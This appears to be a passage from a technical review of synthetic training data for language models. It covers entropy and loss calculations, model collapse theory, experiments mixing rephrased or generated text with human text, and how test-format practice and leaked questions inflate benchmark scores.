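The human text had the lowest entropy of the four. A weak model spreads its probability over words that the context rules out, and sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces that uncertainty. For example, a model that can't determine who feared violence will write "demonstrators" about half the time, which adds randomness that isn't in the human text. The entropy estimate for the human text is also probably too high, because a two-layer network processing 50 tokens at a time misses much of the structure in real prose. If so, the true gap is wider.

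Synthetic text has low entropy because of capable models, cautious sampling, chat training and repetitive prompts, not simply because a machine wrote it. Most synthetic training text is produced under all four conditions, but a developer could change some of them and get a higher training loss on text from the same generator.

### Eight human outcomes and four synthetic ones

Suppose a model trains on a mixture of human and synthetic documents, of which a fraction s are synthetic, and learns the training data perfectly. Each human document is a single letter from A to H, all eight equally likely, so the entropy is 3 bits. Each synthetic document is a single letter from A to D, all four equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits.

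If nothing tells the model which source a document comes from, it has to learn a single set of probabilities. Each letter from A to D has a probability of (1 − s)/8 + s/4 = (1 + s)/8, and each letter from E to H has (1 − s)/8. The first half of the alphabet together has a probability of (1 + s)/2. To identify a letter, the model must settle which half it is in and then which of four letters it is, which takes 2 more bits either way. The training loss is therefore

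2 + h((1 + s)/2)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. In human text the two halves are equally common, so the human-text loss is

−½ log₂((1 + s)/8) − ½ log₂((1 − s)/8) = 3 − ½ log₂(1 − s²)

Now suppose every document begins with a label giving its source. The model can then learn separate probabilities for human and synthetic text. Its loss is 3 bits on human documents and 2 on synthetic ones, so the training loss is 3(1 − s) + 2s = 3 − s, and the human-text loss stays at 3.

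| Synthetic share | Training loss, no label | Human-text loss, no label | Training loss, label | Human-text loss, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 2.95 | 3.05 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 2.81 | 3.21 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 75% | 2.54 | 3.60 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 2.29 | 4.20 | 2.10 | 3.00 |

Training loss falls with or without labels, and it falls further with them. Without labels, the model gets steadily worse at predicting human text as the share of synthetic text grows, even though it has learned the mixture as well as possible. Labels prevent this decline. A drop in training loss from 3.00 to about 2.5 could therefore come from the unlabeled model with 75% synthetic text, which predicts human text badly, or from the labeled model with 50%, which predicts human text as well as it would have without any synthetic text.

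Without labels, the human-text loss rises slowly at first and then without limit as s approaches 100%, because the probability the model gives E to H approaches zero. The GPT-2 models that Zhu and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern. There was little harm at a 25% share, and most of the harm came once no human text was left. Labels don't help at 100%, because a model trained on no human documents can't learn anything about them.

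Real documents rarely carry labels, but they are long, and their opening lines usually show what kind of document they are. A page that begins with "Welcome to this unit on photosynthesis" is unlikely to turn into a forum argument. This makes the ideal case much closer to the labeled example. A perfect model of the mixture gives any human document at least 1 − s times the probability that a perfect model of human text would, because human documents make up that fraction of the mixture. The mixture model's extra loss on the whole document is therefore at most log₂(1/(1 − s)) bits, however long the document is. That limit is 1 bit at a 50% synthetic share and 3.3 bits at 90%. Over a 1,000-token document, 3.3 bits is a negligible 0.003 bits or so per token.

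Real models fall well short of this ideal. In the floor E(R) that Roberts and colleagues fitted, for example, the penalty for losing natural text is far above this limit. A real model has a limited size and a limited amount of human text to learn from, and each synthetic document in a fixed training budget replaces a human one. But the calculation shows that low-entropy text in the mixture need not make a model worse at predicting human text, so any substantial harm must have some further cause.

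### How predictable real synthetic text is

The most direct evidence for Cosmopedia comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used Llama-3-8B to measure the perplexity of documents from Cosmopedia and Dolma. Most of the synthetic Cosmopedia documents had perplexities below 14 (a loss of 2.6 nats per token), while the human-written Dolma documents ranged up to more than 100 (4.6 nats). Dolma's histogram has a sharp peak at low perplexity and a long tail of hard-to-predict documents, which Cosmopedia's lacks. Scoring with StableLM-Zephyr-3B gave different values but the same shapes.

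Zhu and colleagues also counted words and pairs of adjacent words, and found that some pairs were much more common in Cosmopedia than in the human text. When they sorted the words and pairs into 10,000 groups, the synthetic text was concentrated in a few groups, while the human text was spread over many more.

Some of that difference must come from subject matter, since Dolma also contains code and badly formatted web pages. Rewriting offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the subject the same. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports GPT-2's perplexity on personal narratives written by people and on rewrites of them by three recent models. The last column converts the perplexities to loss.

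| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | Change in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 22.8 | – |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | −0.04 |
| Rewritten by Claude Sonnet | 20.7 | −0.10 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | −0.25 |

All three made the stories easier to predict, but by very different amounts. The largest change is about four times the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and the smallest is a little less than that difference. Choosing a different rewriter could therefore change a developer's training loss by more than a major improvement in the model would.

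By the identity above, a text's loss under GPT-2 or Llama is its entropy plus the scoring model's divergence from it, so these scores don't measure entropy alone. Synthetic text could score well because it has low entropy, or because the scoring model happens to assign high probability to the same phrases as the model that wrote it. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In a sample of 200 texts, the machine-written ones had a lower average GPT-2 perplexity than the human ones, 30.2 against 40.0. But they compressed less well with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, shrinking to 58.7% of their original size, while the human texts shrank to 54.1%. The paper suggests that models choose safe continuations but use a wider vocabulary than people do, which is the opposite of what *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*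 found.

The gzip result is weak evidence against lower entropy. Gzip saves space mainly by finding repeated strings of characters, and it doesn't model grammar or meaning, so it misses most of what makes prose predictable. Both methods can only overestimate entropy, and the ranking they give depends on how much each misses.

Training a model on each corpus is a better test, because the model adapts to that corpus and the result doesn't reflect another model's biases. In this test, synthetic text was easier for Zhu and colleagues' GPT-2 and OLMo models and for the Pleias team's models. Together with the histograms, these results make it very likely that the synthetic corpora in these studies have lower entropy, though how much lower is uncertain.

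### Replies from people and from models

A comparison from Stanford shows what kinds of writing are missing from the tail of synthetic data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe an attempt to train a model to reply to Reddit posts as people do. One post asked whether social media and politics were ruining the reader's life. A language model gave a balanced answer, and when prompted more carefully, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Reddit users mocked the question, got emotional about it or explained why Reddit had become so political. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

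Wu and Khatua then used an open model, Qwen3-8B, to calculate the average log probability per token of each reply. Replies by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable to Qwen as its own, although a different company trained Qwen. The averages for human replies covered a much wider and lower range. Wu and Khatua explain this with the hypothesis that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world. A more modest explanation is that both models are chat assistants trained to give the same kind of helpful answer.

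They also trained two models by reinforcement learning, one on 10,000 synthetic replies and one on about as many human replies, with the same algorithm and amount of computation. The reward measured how similar the model's reply was to the actual one. It rose steadily on synthetic replies, which alone would have suggested that the method worked, but it barely moved on human replies.

The reward in that experiment isn't a training loss, but it also depends on how predictable the replies are. A model can score well when nearly all the replies to a post make the same point, by learning to make that point. If people reply in a dozen different ways, even a perfect simulator will often produce a different reply from the one in the data, which lowers the highest average reward it can get. This accounts for part of the gap between the two curves. Wu and Khatua don't separate this effect from a failure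 to learn, and they don't report testing on real replies the model they trained on synthetic ones.

### Classifiers trained on generated pictures

Research on images supplies that missing test. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, used 13 image generators, released from 2022 to 2025, to make training pictures for 200 kinds of object, such as goldfish and lawn mowers. For each generator they trained a standard image classifier from its pictures alone, then tested it on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs. The prompts gave only the name of the object. These are the results for four of the generators and for a classifier trained on real photographs:

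| Training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures from the same source | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

Across all 13 generators, classifiers that did better on synthetic test pictures usually did worse on real photographs, with a rank correlation of about −0.77 between the two accuracies. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures got almost every synthetic test picture right and nine tenths of the real ones wrong. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was an exception, because the classifier trained on its pictures did poorly on both tests (51.6% and 30.5%).

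Adamkiewicz and colleagues rule out poor training as the cause, because the classifiers did so well on new synthetic pictures. They point instead to narrow, easily separated classes. A recent generator prompted for a goldfish tends to produce a sharp, centered fish on a plain background. A classifier can easily tell that from an equally tidy picture of a lawn mower without learning what goldfish look like in a murky pond. When the researchers used detailed captions of real photographs as prompts, the pictures became more varied and the classifiers did better on real photographs.

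Captions did little to improve the fine detail of the generated pictures. Unrealistic textures also harmed the classifiers, so the lack of variety explains only part of the fall to 9.9%. The experiment is equivalent to a synthetic share of 100%, so it offers no evidence about mixtures. It is useful here because the researchers tested the same classifiers on both real and synthetic pictures, and a developer relying on the synthetic test would have chosen one of the worst.

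### What easier text leaves unexplained

Lower entropy explains why the training loss falls, but not why a model trained on the text would become more or less capable. The labeled and unlabeled models above trained on text of exactly the same difficulty, but only one got worse at predicting human text. Adding rephrased text lowered the loss on human text in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and adding generated textbooks raised it in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, even though the added text was probably easier to predict than the human text in both cases.

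A model trained on one word repeated forever would reach a loss near zero but learn only to repeat that word. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses GPT-2 perplexity to check whether generated text looks natural. Real web text scores 25.4, and the paper treats a score far below that as a sign of degenerate repetition. A score far above it suggests noise.

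Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, came closest to testing the effect of difficulty alone. They had Llama 3.1 8B simplify 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu paragraph by paragraph, using shorter sentences and more common words but keeping the same content. If a rewrite was much too long or too short, they dropped the paragraph from both versions to keep the two collections matched.

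The simplified version had about half as many distinct words as the original, 2.76 million against 5.23 million. Its unigram entropy, which measures how unpredictable a word is without any context, was 9.87 bits, down from 10.58. Models of 28 million to 500 million parameters were trained on each version, with a single pass over the text. As the models got smaller, perplexity worsened much less on the simplified text than on the original, presumably because small models handle simple sentences better than complicated ones.

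The easier text made little difference to what the models could do. Velasco and Roque trained them further on seven language-understanding tasks, and the average scores were about the same for both versions of the text. Without that further training, models trained on the simplified text did better on tests of grammar and other linguistic knowledge, while those trained on the original did better on tests of world knowledge and of keeping track of things mentioned in a story. The simplified version was also about a seventh shorter, so some of the missing world knowledge may be details that Llama left out.

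## Whether synthetic text itself makes models worse at predicting human text

Adding rephrased text to a small human corpus lowered the loss on human text, while replacing human text with generated textbooks raised it. The experiments measured different things, so these results don't contradict each other. Synthetic text could raise the loss on human text in three ways: it may lack the rarer kinds of human text, it may displace human text that the model would otherwise have trained on, or it may take up some of a small model's limited capacity. In Zhu and colleagues' mixtures, displacement accounts for nearly all of the increase in loss when 50% of the text is synthetic, and most of it at 75%. The lack of rarer kinds of text matters most when no human text is left, and there is little evidence that limited capacity matters much.

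### Adding synthetic text and substituting it

Let L(H, S) be the human-text loss of a model trained on H human tokens and S synthetic ones. Kim and colleagues kept H fixed and added synthetic text, so they measured L(H, S) − L(H, 0). Zhu and colleagues kept the total, T, fixed, so they measured L(T − S, S) − L(T, 0). Their difference splits into two parts:

L(T − S, S) − L(T, 0) = [L(T − S, S) − L(T − S, 0)] + [L(T − S, 0) − L(T, 0)]

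The first bracket is the effect of adding synthetic text to the human text that remains. The second is the effect of removing S human tokens, which is the same whether or not anything replaces them. Training on less human text almost always raises the loss, so the same synthetic text can lower the loss when a developer adds it to the human text but raise it when it replaces some of that text.

Under the token-effectiveness law of Qin and colleagues, suppose a paraphrased token is worth 0.4 of a fresh human token. A developer with 10 billion human tokens who adds 10 billion paraphrased ones has the equivalent of 14 billion. A developer with 20 billion human tokens who replaces half of them also has the equivalent of 14 billion. Both end up with the same model, which is better than one trained on 10 billion human tokens but worse than one trained on 20 billion.

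Zhu and colleagues needed a control model trained on the same human tokens, with nothing added, to separate the two brackets. They didn't train one, but their appendix lists perplexities for GPT-2 after one to five passes over 8.4 billion tokens. These figures allow a rough substitute for the control, a comparison between models that have processed the same number of human tokens.

| Human tokens | Synthetic tokens | WikiText-103 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb | C4 |
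|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion, read once | none | 43.62 | 40.18 | 54.85 | 45.87 |
| 4.2 billion, read twice | 8.4 billion | 43.15 | 41.42 | 54.34 | 46.06 |
| 2.1 billion, read four times | 25.2 billion | 43.42 | 44.81 | 56.77 | 47.87 |
| 8.4 billion, read twice | none | 38.57 | 35.84 | 49.10 | 41.00 |

The half-synthetic model in the second row has a loss 0.119 nats higher, on average, than the human-only model in the last row, which trained on the same total number of tokens. The difference is only 0.004 nats when it is compared with the human-only model in the first row, which processed the same number of human tokens. Almost all of the harm that Cosmopedia appears to cause in the first comparison therefore came from the missing human text.

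At a 75% share, the same calculation on the first three test sets gives a total harm of 0.252 nats, of which displacement accounts for 0.205. The remaining 0.046 could come from the synthetic text, but that model was also trained on its human text four times. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that training twice on the same Wikipedia text, instead of once on twice as much, raises the loss only modestly, while heavier repetition does substantial damage. For mathematical text, the loss increased only slightly at four passes. So repetition may explain part of the 0.046.

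Another flaw in this substitute favors the synthetic text. If the figures come from checkpoints of one long run, the half-synthetic model was further along in training and had probably reached a lower learning rate, which usually reduces the loss. A proper control would be a separate model trained on 4.2 billion human tokens, with the same repetition and its own learning-rate schedule.

The studies that added text have a bias too. Kim and colleagues tuned the synthetic share and the number of passes for each experiment, and they point out that more rephrasings should therefore almost never hurt, because tuning can reduce their use. In Qin and colleagues' equation, a synthetic token is worth between zero and one fresh token, so added text can't raise the predicted loss. Both studies show that synthetic text can help when developers mix it in carefully, but neither rules out harm when they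 don't.

In one study, Yu and Xiong compared rewrites with both repeated and fresh human text. At the two larger model sizes, training on the rewrites gave better results than training on either, though on task accuracy rather than loss.

The distinction between adding and substituting doesn't reconcile every result. Roberts and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with rewrites and got a lower loss on Paloma. That requires the first bracket to be negative and large enough to outweigh the effect of removing the human text. The bracket's value depends on the synthetic text and on what the human text lacked.

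### Training on the output of earlier models

The theory of model collapse is about text that is missing from synthetic data. In the original setup, a model trains on human text and generates a corpus, a second model trains on that corpus and generates another, and so on. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified when they introduced the term. The first is statistical, because a finite sample leaves out some rare text. The second is that a real model can't represent the distribution of human text exactly.

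The statistical error alone can eliminate rare text. Suppose a word follows a certain phrase once in 1,000 times, and a model generates 1,000 continuations of the phrase. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If a second model learns only the frequencies in that sample, it gives the missing word a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it.

Seddik and colleagues proved that a chain of such models, each trained only on the previous one's output, always ends with a single possible token after each phrase. They tracked the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 when only one token remains. Its expected value after m rounds of n samples each is

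S(m) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^m × (1 − S(0))

With four equally likely tokens, S(0) is 0.25. With 100 samples per round, the expected value of S is 0.26 after one round and 0.73 after 100, and complete collapse takes at least 100 rounds on average. A single round does very little damage to common words but can eliminate rare ones.

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe worked out the growth of the error for linear regression, and Zhu and colleagues build on their result. The first model fits T data points with d input variables, where the measurements contain random noise of variance σ². It then generates new measurements, with fresh noise, for the next model to fit. The expected error of the nth model is

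E(n) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the first model has an error of 0.1, the second 0.2 and the tenth 1.0. Each model inherits all the earlier models' errors and adds a new one of the same expected size.

This assumes that each round throws away all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when developers keep the original data and add each new synthetic batch to it. The nth batch is then only one part in n of the training data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the expected squared error:

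E(n) = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. In the example, the error levels off below 0.165, however many rounds follow.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that, in this result, the error stays bounded as synthetic data accumulates, even though the real fraction of the data falls toward zero. A constant fraction of real data is therefore enough to prevent collapse, but it is not necessary. Seddik and colleagues are more cautious and recommend using considerably less generated text than original text. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature, including unlimited growth in error, convergence on a few outputs, and the amplification of earlier models' artifacts.

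Even with accumulation, the regression theory predicts that synthetic data hurts a little. The second model in the example has an error of 0.125, compared with 0.1 for a model trained on the original data alone. Kim and colleagues found the opposite, because the theory leaves out two things. Its generator learns only from the original data, while Llama 3.1 8B had trained on far more text than the 200 million tokens it rephrased. The theory also uses least-squares regression, which extracts everything useful from the data in one fit, whereas a neural network doesn't and can benefit from training on the same content in other words. This second difference would explain why rewriting still helped when Roberts and colleagues trained the rewriter almost entirely on the same scarce corpus.

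### One round and the lost tail

Most experiments on synthetic pretraining, including those with Cosmopedia, use only one round of generation and train a different model from the one that generated the text. Zhu and colleagues call any harm in this situation "non-iterative model collapse". The growth in error over many rounds is little evidence of what happens after one, but rare text can still be lost, especially because samplers discard unlikely tokens by design.

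*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes collapse as a change in scaling laws. The effects it describes include losing the usual improvement with scale and "un-learning" skills. The paper tests its theory with a transformer trained on arithmetic and with Llama 2 on text. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, a missing tail of rare text cuts off the scaling law, so more data stops helping.

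Suppose a corpus of human text consists of statements of fact, and the share of statements about the ith most common fact is proportional to 1/i². If a model memorizes every fact in its training data, about 0.7% of new human statements will be about facts it hasn't seen after training on 10,000 statements from this corpus, and about 0.07% after a million. Now suppose a generator states only the 100 most common facts. If the model trains on the generator's output instead, the share will be about 0.8% after 10,000 statements, which is only slightly worse. But after a million it will still be 0.6%, and training on more of the generator's output can't reduce it further.

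The all-Cosmopedia GPT-2 model shows this kind of limit. Its perplexity on C4 was 128.25 after one pass over 8.4 billion tokens and 106.55 after five, compared with 45.87 for the model trained for one pass on Dolma. Some of that plateau comes from repeating the same text. But a model trained for one pass on a mixture of the same size, with only 2.1 billion human tokens, reached 58.60.

### Attempts to recover human-like text

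Zhu and colleagues' counts of words and word pairs had shown how narrow Cosmopedia is, and a much finer grouping gave the same result. They then tried to select the most human-like documents, using an existing method called DSIR. It estimates how common each word and word pair is in human and in synthetic text, and gives every document a weight:

weight = probability under human frequencies / probability under synthetic frequencies

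It then samples documents according to these weights, so it is more likely to choose a Cosmopedia document that uses word pairs more typical of Dolma.

The selection didn't help much. An OLMo model trained on 8.4 billion selected tokens had a worse average perplexity on the seven test collections than one trained without selection (727 compared with 663). A smaller selection of 0.6 billion tokens, passed through 14 times in training, lowered the average to 608, but results improved on three collections and worsened on four. Zhu and colleagues conclude that selection can't correct the mismatch.

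Their own results don't fully support that conclusion, because filtering Cosmopedia by perplexity improved predictions on all seven collections. With 9 billion tokens in a single pass, the average fell to 521. With 0.97 billion tokens read 14 times, it fell to 353, although that model trained for about 60% longer than the one trained on unfiltered data. These OLMo models predicted all text badly, so the exact sizes of the improvements mean little, but some kinds of selection clearly helped. Even the best result was far from the 148 of the model trained on human text, and a filter can only select from documents that the generator wrote.

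Since selection hadn't closed the gap, the researchers started from human text and changed as little of it as possible. Their method, token editing, uses Llama-3-8B to calculate the probability of each token in a human document. If the probability is at least 0.99, the method draws a replacement from the model's eight most likely tokens. It leaves the less predictable tokens unchanged. For linear regression, Zhu and colleagues proved that the error under repeated editing never exceeds 2σ²d/(T − d − 1), which is twice the error of a model trained on the original data.

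The method probably changes very few tokens. If it draws replacements according to Llama's own probabilities, it will pick the original token at least 99 times out of 100. About 12.5% of tokens in one instruction dataset were above the threshold, so only about one token in 800 would change.

Editing raised the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, trained from scratch on 6 billion tokens, from 32.75% to 33.11% on eight tasks. This 0.36-point gain is smaller than the standard error of about half a point calculated earlier for OLMo's six-task average. The model was also barely above guessing on several tasks, scoring 54.13% on PIQA, where guessing gets 50%, and 25.94% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%. Its BoolQ score of 38.65% is about what a model would get by always answering "no".

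The results are somewhat better when existing models are trained further. On biomedical text, OLMo averaged 40.89 with editing and 38.83 without, though more than half of that gain came from one test. Including the run from scratch, editing raised the average in all twelve comparisons, mostly by less than half a point. Editing may therefore have a small real benefit, but Zhu and colleagues judged the edited data by task accuracy, so these results don't show whether it improves the prediction of human text.

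### Text from several generators

Another way to recover missing text is to use several generators, since different models may leave out different things. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, by Schaffelder and Gatt, tests this in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. They took about 15,000 questions and tasks with human answers, then had language models write new answers. A Llama model wrote all the new answers for one dataset, while Llama and three models from other developers wrote them for the other.

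They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters for three passes, then measured their perplexity on human answers held out from training. The means below exclude outliers.

| Fine-tuning answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One small generator | 11.04 | 6.88 |
| Several small generators | 6.88 | 5.11 |
| One medium generator | – | 5.86 |
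| Several medium generators | – | 4.42 |
| One large generator | – | 5.71 |
| Several large generators | – | 4.86 |
| People | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Fine-tuning on answers from several generators led to lower perplexity than fine-tuning on answers from one generator in all four comparisons. Answers from one small generator made both models worse at predicting human answers than before fine-tuning, while answers from several generators made them better. Fine-tuning on human answers still worked best.

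However, the single source was always a Llama model, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on its own answers. The datasets from several generators therefore contained both more variety and more text from outside the Llama family. Fine-tuning on answers from one outside model, such as Qwen, would show whether variety itself matters, but Schaffelder and Gatt did not test this.

The generators also had a lot in common. The smaller Llama model's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on other small models' answers and 7.04 on human ones. Measured by loss, the other models' answers were only about 40% of the way from Llama's own answers to human ones. Combining generators can only fill gaps that they don't all share. How far the result applies to pretraining is also uncertain, because these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

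### Rephrased text and textbooks in one experiment

The most systematic comparison of different kinds of synthetic text comes from Kang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, who presented it at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. They used more than 100,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Their main experiments all used the same model design and settings. Synthetic text made up 0, 33, 67 or 100% of a fixed total, so Kang and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, tested the effect of replacing human text with synthetic text.

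The human text came from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages. The Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text from it: rephrasings in the style of Wikipedia, rephrasings as questions and answers, and generated textbooks.

Their examples show how much of the source each method keeps. The Wikipedia-style version of a shop's page for a Porsche intercooler drops the navigation links but keeps the model years, the two finishes and the two-week wait for the black one. To write a textbook, Mistral first turned a web page into a ten-chapter outline, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. A page about baseball became a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, and its outline mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two main training fields. Any fact missing from the outline was lost unless Mistral could supply it from its training, and any mistake in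 the outline could spread into a whole chapter.

For models with 1 billion parameters, these were the main results on human text:

- Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Models trained on either needed about the same number of tokens to reach a given loss.
- With one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Raising the share to two thirds made little difference.
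- Textbooks alone did worse than web text, as already noted, especially with little data.

The speed-up is large even though the improvement in loss is small, because loss falls slowly as data grows. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, going from 100 billion tokens to 500 billion lowers the loss by about 0.12 nats, and going to a trillion lowers it by about 0.16. A mixture that improves the loss by that much can therefore match the original loss with 80 to 90% fewer training tokens.

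Since the total amount of training text was fixed, the one-third mixture had less human text than the baseline and still did better. Its rephrased text was more useful for training than the web text it replaced. Dolma's text is harder to improve on, which helps explain why replacing some of it with synthetic text did harm in Zhu and colleagues' mixtures.

To find the best share more precisely, they trained about 400 more models on ten shares. For Wikipedia-style text, the best share was about 30% at all scales. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small experiments toward 30% in larger ones. The 30% figure is approximate because they tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

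They also compared rephrasings by Llama 3 models of different sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model's text was consistently better than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's text was no better than the 8-billion model's, and its Wikipedia-style text was worse. Larger generators know more, so this is another sign that the benefit doesn't come mainly from passing on the generator's knowledge.

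Kang and colleagues then tested whether missing words explained the results. Models had a high loss on some tokens that were common in the test text but rare in one or more of the training sets. These included Danish and Turkish words and a full stop followed by a blank line, which was rare in the web text. Some of the benefit of rephrasing may therefore come from clean paragraph breaks. But CommonCrawl didn't produce the best models, even though it had the widest vocabulary and its word frequencies were the closest to those of the test text. Missing words can raise the loss, but they don't determine which training text is best.

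Kang and colleagues consider their textbook results largely consistent with model collapse, but the results don't fit the lost-tail theory very well. Under that theory, synthetic text does almost as well as human text at first and falls behind as the amount of data grows. In their experiments, textbooks did the most harm when there was little data, and the best textbook share grew with scale. Their fitted equations even give textbooks alone a lower eventual loss than web text, although this extrapolation is weak evidence. A simpler explanation is that models trained on textbooks start out unfamiliar with the style of the test text and need a lot of data to make up for it.

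### Limited capacity

A model with few parameters might also predict human text worse because it has to use some of them to fit synthetic text. If this is an important cause, the harm from a given synthetic share should shrink as models grow. *Strong Model Collapse*, a later paper from Dohmatob's group, similarly conjectures that larger models may reduce the problem without eliminating it, according to Kang and colleagues. They say the paper also reports collapse with as little as 1% synthetic text in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

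Hao and colleagues' result on Python code fits that prediction, since rewrites raised the loss of their two smaller models but lowered it for the largest. Kang and colleagues' results point the other way. When they trained models of different sizes on 50 billion tokens, a two-thirds share of rephrased text became marginally worse than a one-third share as the models grew, and the advantage of adding some synthetic textbooks seemed to shrink. This doesn't rule out a capacity effect, because a large model trained on only 50 billion tokens is short of data, so replacing human text with synthetic text should hurt it more.

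The scaling experiments by Roberts and colleagues are better evidence against a large capacity effect. A given share of synthetic data had nearly the same effect on their smallest models as on their largest. If learning two kinds of text had made the small models much worse, the rewrites would have helped them less than they helped the large models.

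## Whether benchmarks or human-text loss come closer to capability

When benchmark scores and human-text loss both rise, as Hao and colleagues found with their rewritten web pages, the model may have become more capable or only better prepared for the tests. Which measurement to believe depends partly on the ability being measured. Knowledge means recalling facts that aren't in the prompt, reasoning means working out an answer step by step, and coverage means predicting the full range of what people write. Human-text loss mostly measures coverage. Benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning more directly, but familiarity with a test can raise scores more than most changes to the training mixture do.

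### Practice with the form of the question

Synthetic text is often formatted like a test. One of the textbook prompts described earlier asks for a multiple-choice question at the end of each unit, and FinePhrase includes mathematical word problems. Training on such text gives a model practice with test formats, whatever else it learns.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this kind of practice raises benchmark scores. The researchers compared 56 base models (models without chat training) of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about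 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the lettered list of options. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, researchers usually score each answer by its probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had almost no lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options in the prompt, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. When they removed the list from MMLU, the lead fell below one point. Memorized answers can't easily explain these changes, because the questions stayed the same.

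The newer models' developers had used various practices that could have this effect, such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text, and the study doesn't test synthetic text separately. But a synthetic collection with many multiple-choice questions would presumably help in the same way. A seven-point lead is also about three times the average gain that Hao and colleagues reported.

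Unfamiliarity with the format can also hide what small models know. The older models scored above chance on MMLU only at about 10^22 operations of training compute, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After 64,000 practice questions, models scored above chance at about 6 × 10^20 operations, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Many of the models in the synthetic-data experiments were trained with less than 10^22 operations, so a score near chance is weak evidence that they lack the knowledge.

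### Old questions and new ones

Training text can also contain the test questions. One way to check is to write a new test of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. People shown five problems, one of them new, picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was no harder.

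Scores fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and the Mistral models did worse at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Training on synthetic text is an obvious possible explanation for Phi's drop, but the experiment can't identify the cause.

Memorized questions seem to explain only part of the drop. A model that has seen a test should give its questions a high probability, but Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between that probability and the size of the drop. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its training relied on a second model that graded the steps of solutions and was itself trained on synthetic data. The researchers suspect that this process passed on information about GSM8K's solutions even if the questions never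 appeared in the training text.

A model whose score drops on new problems may still be able to do the mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

Recent models have shown larger drops on altered tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports scores on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may also be harder than the originals, a possibility the GSM1k researchers took care to rule out for their own problems.

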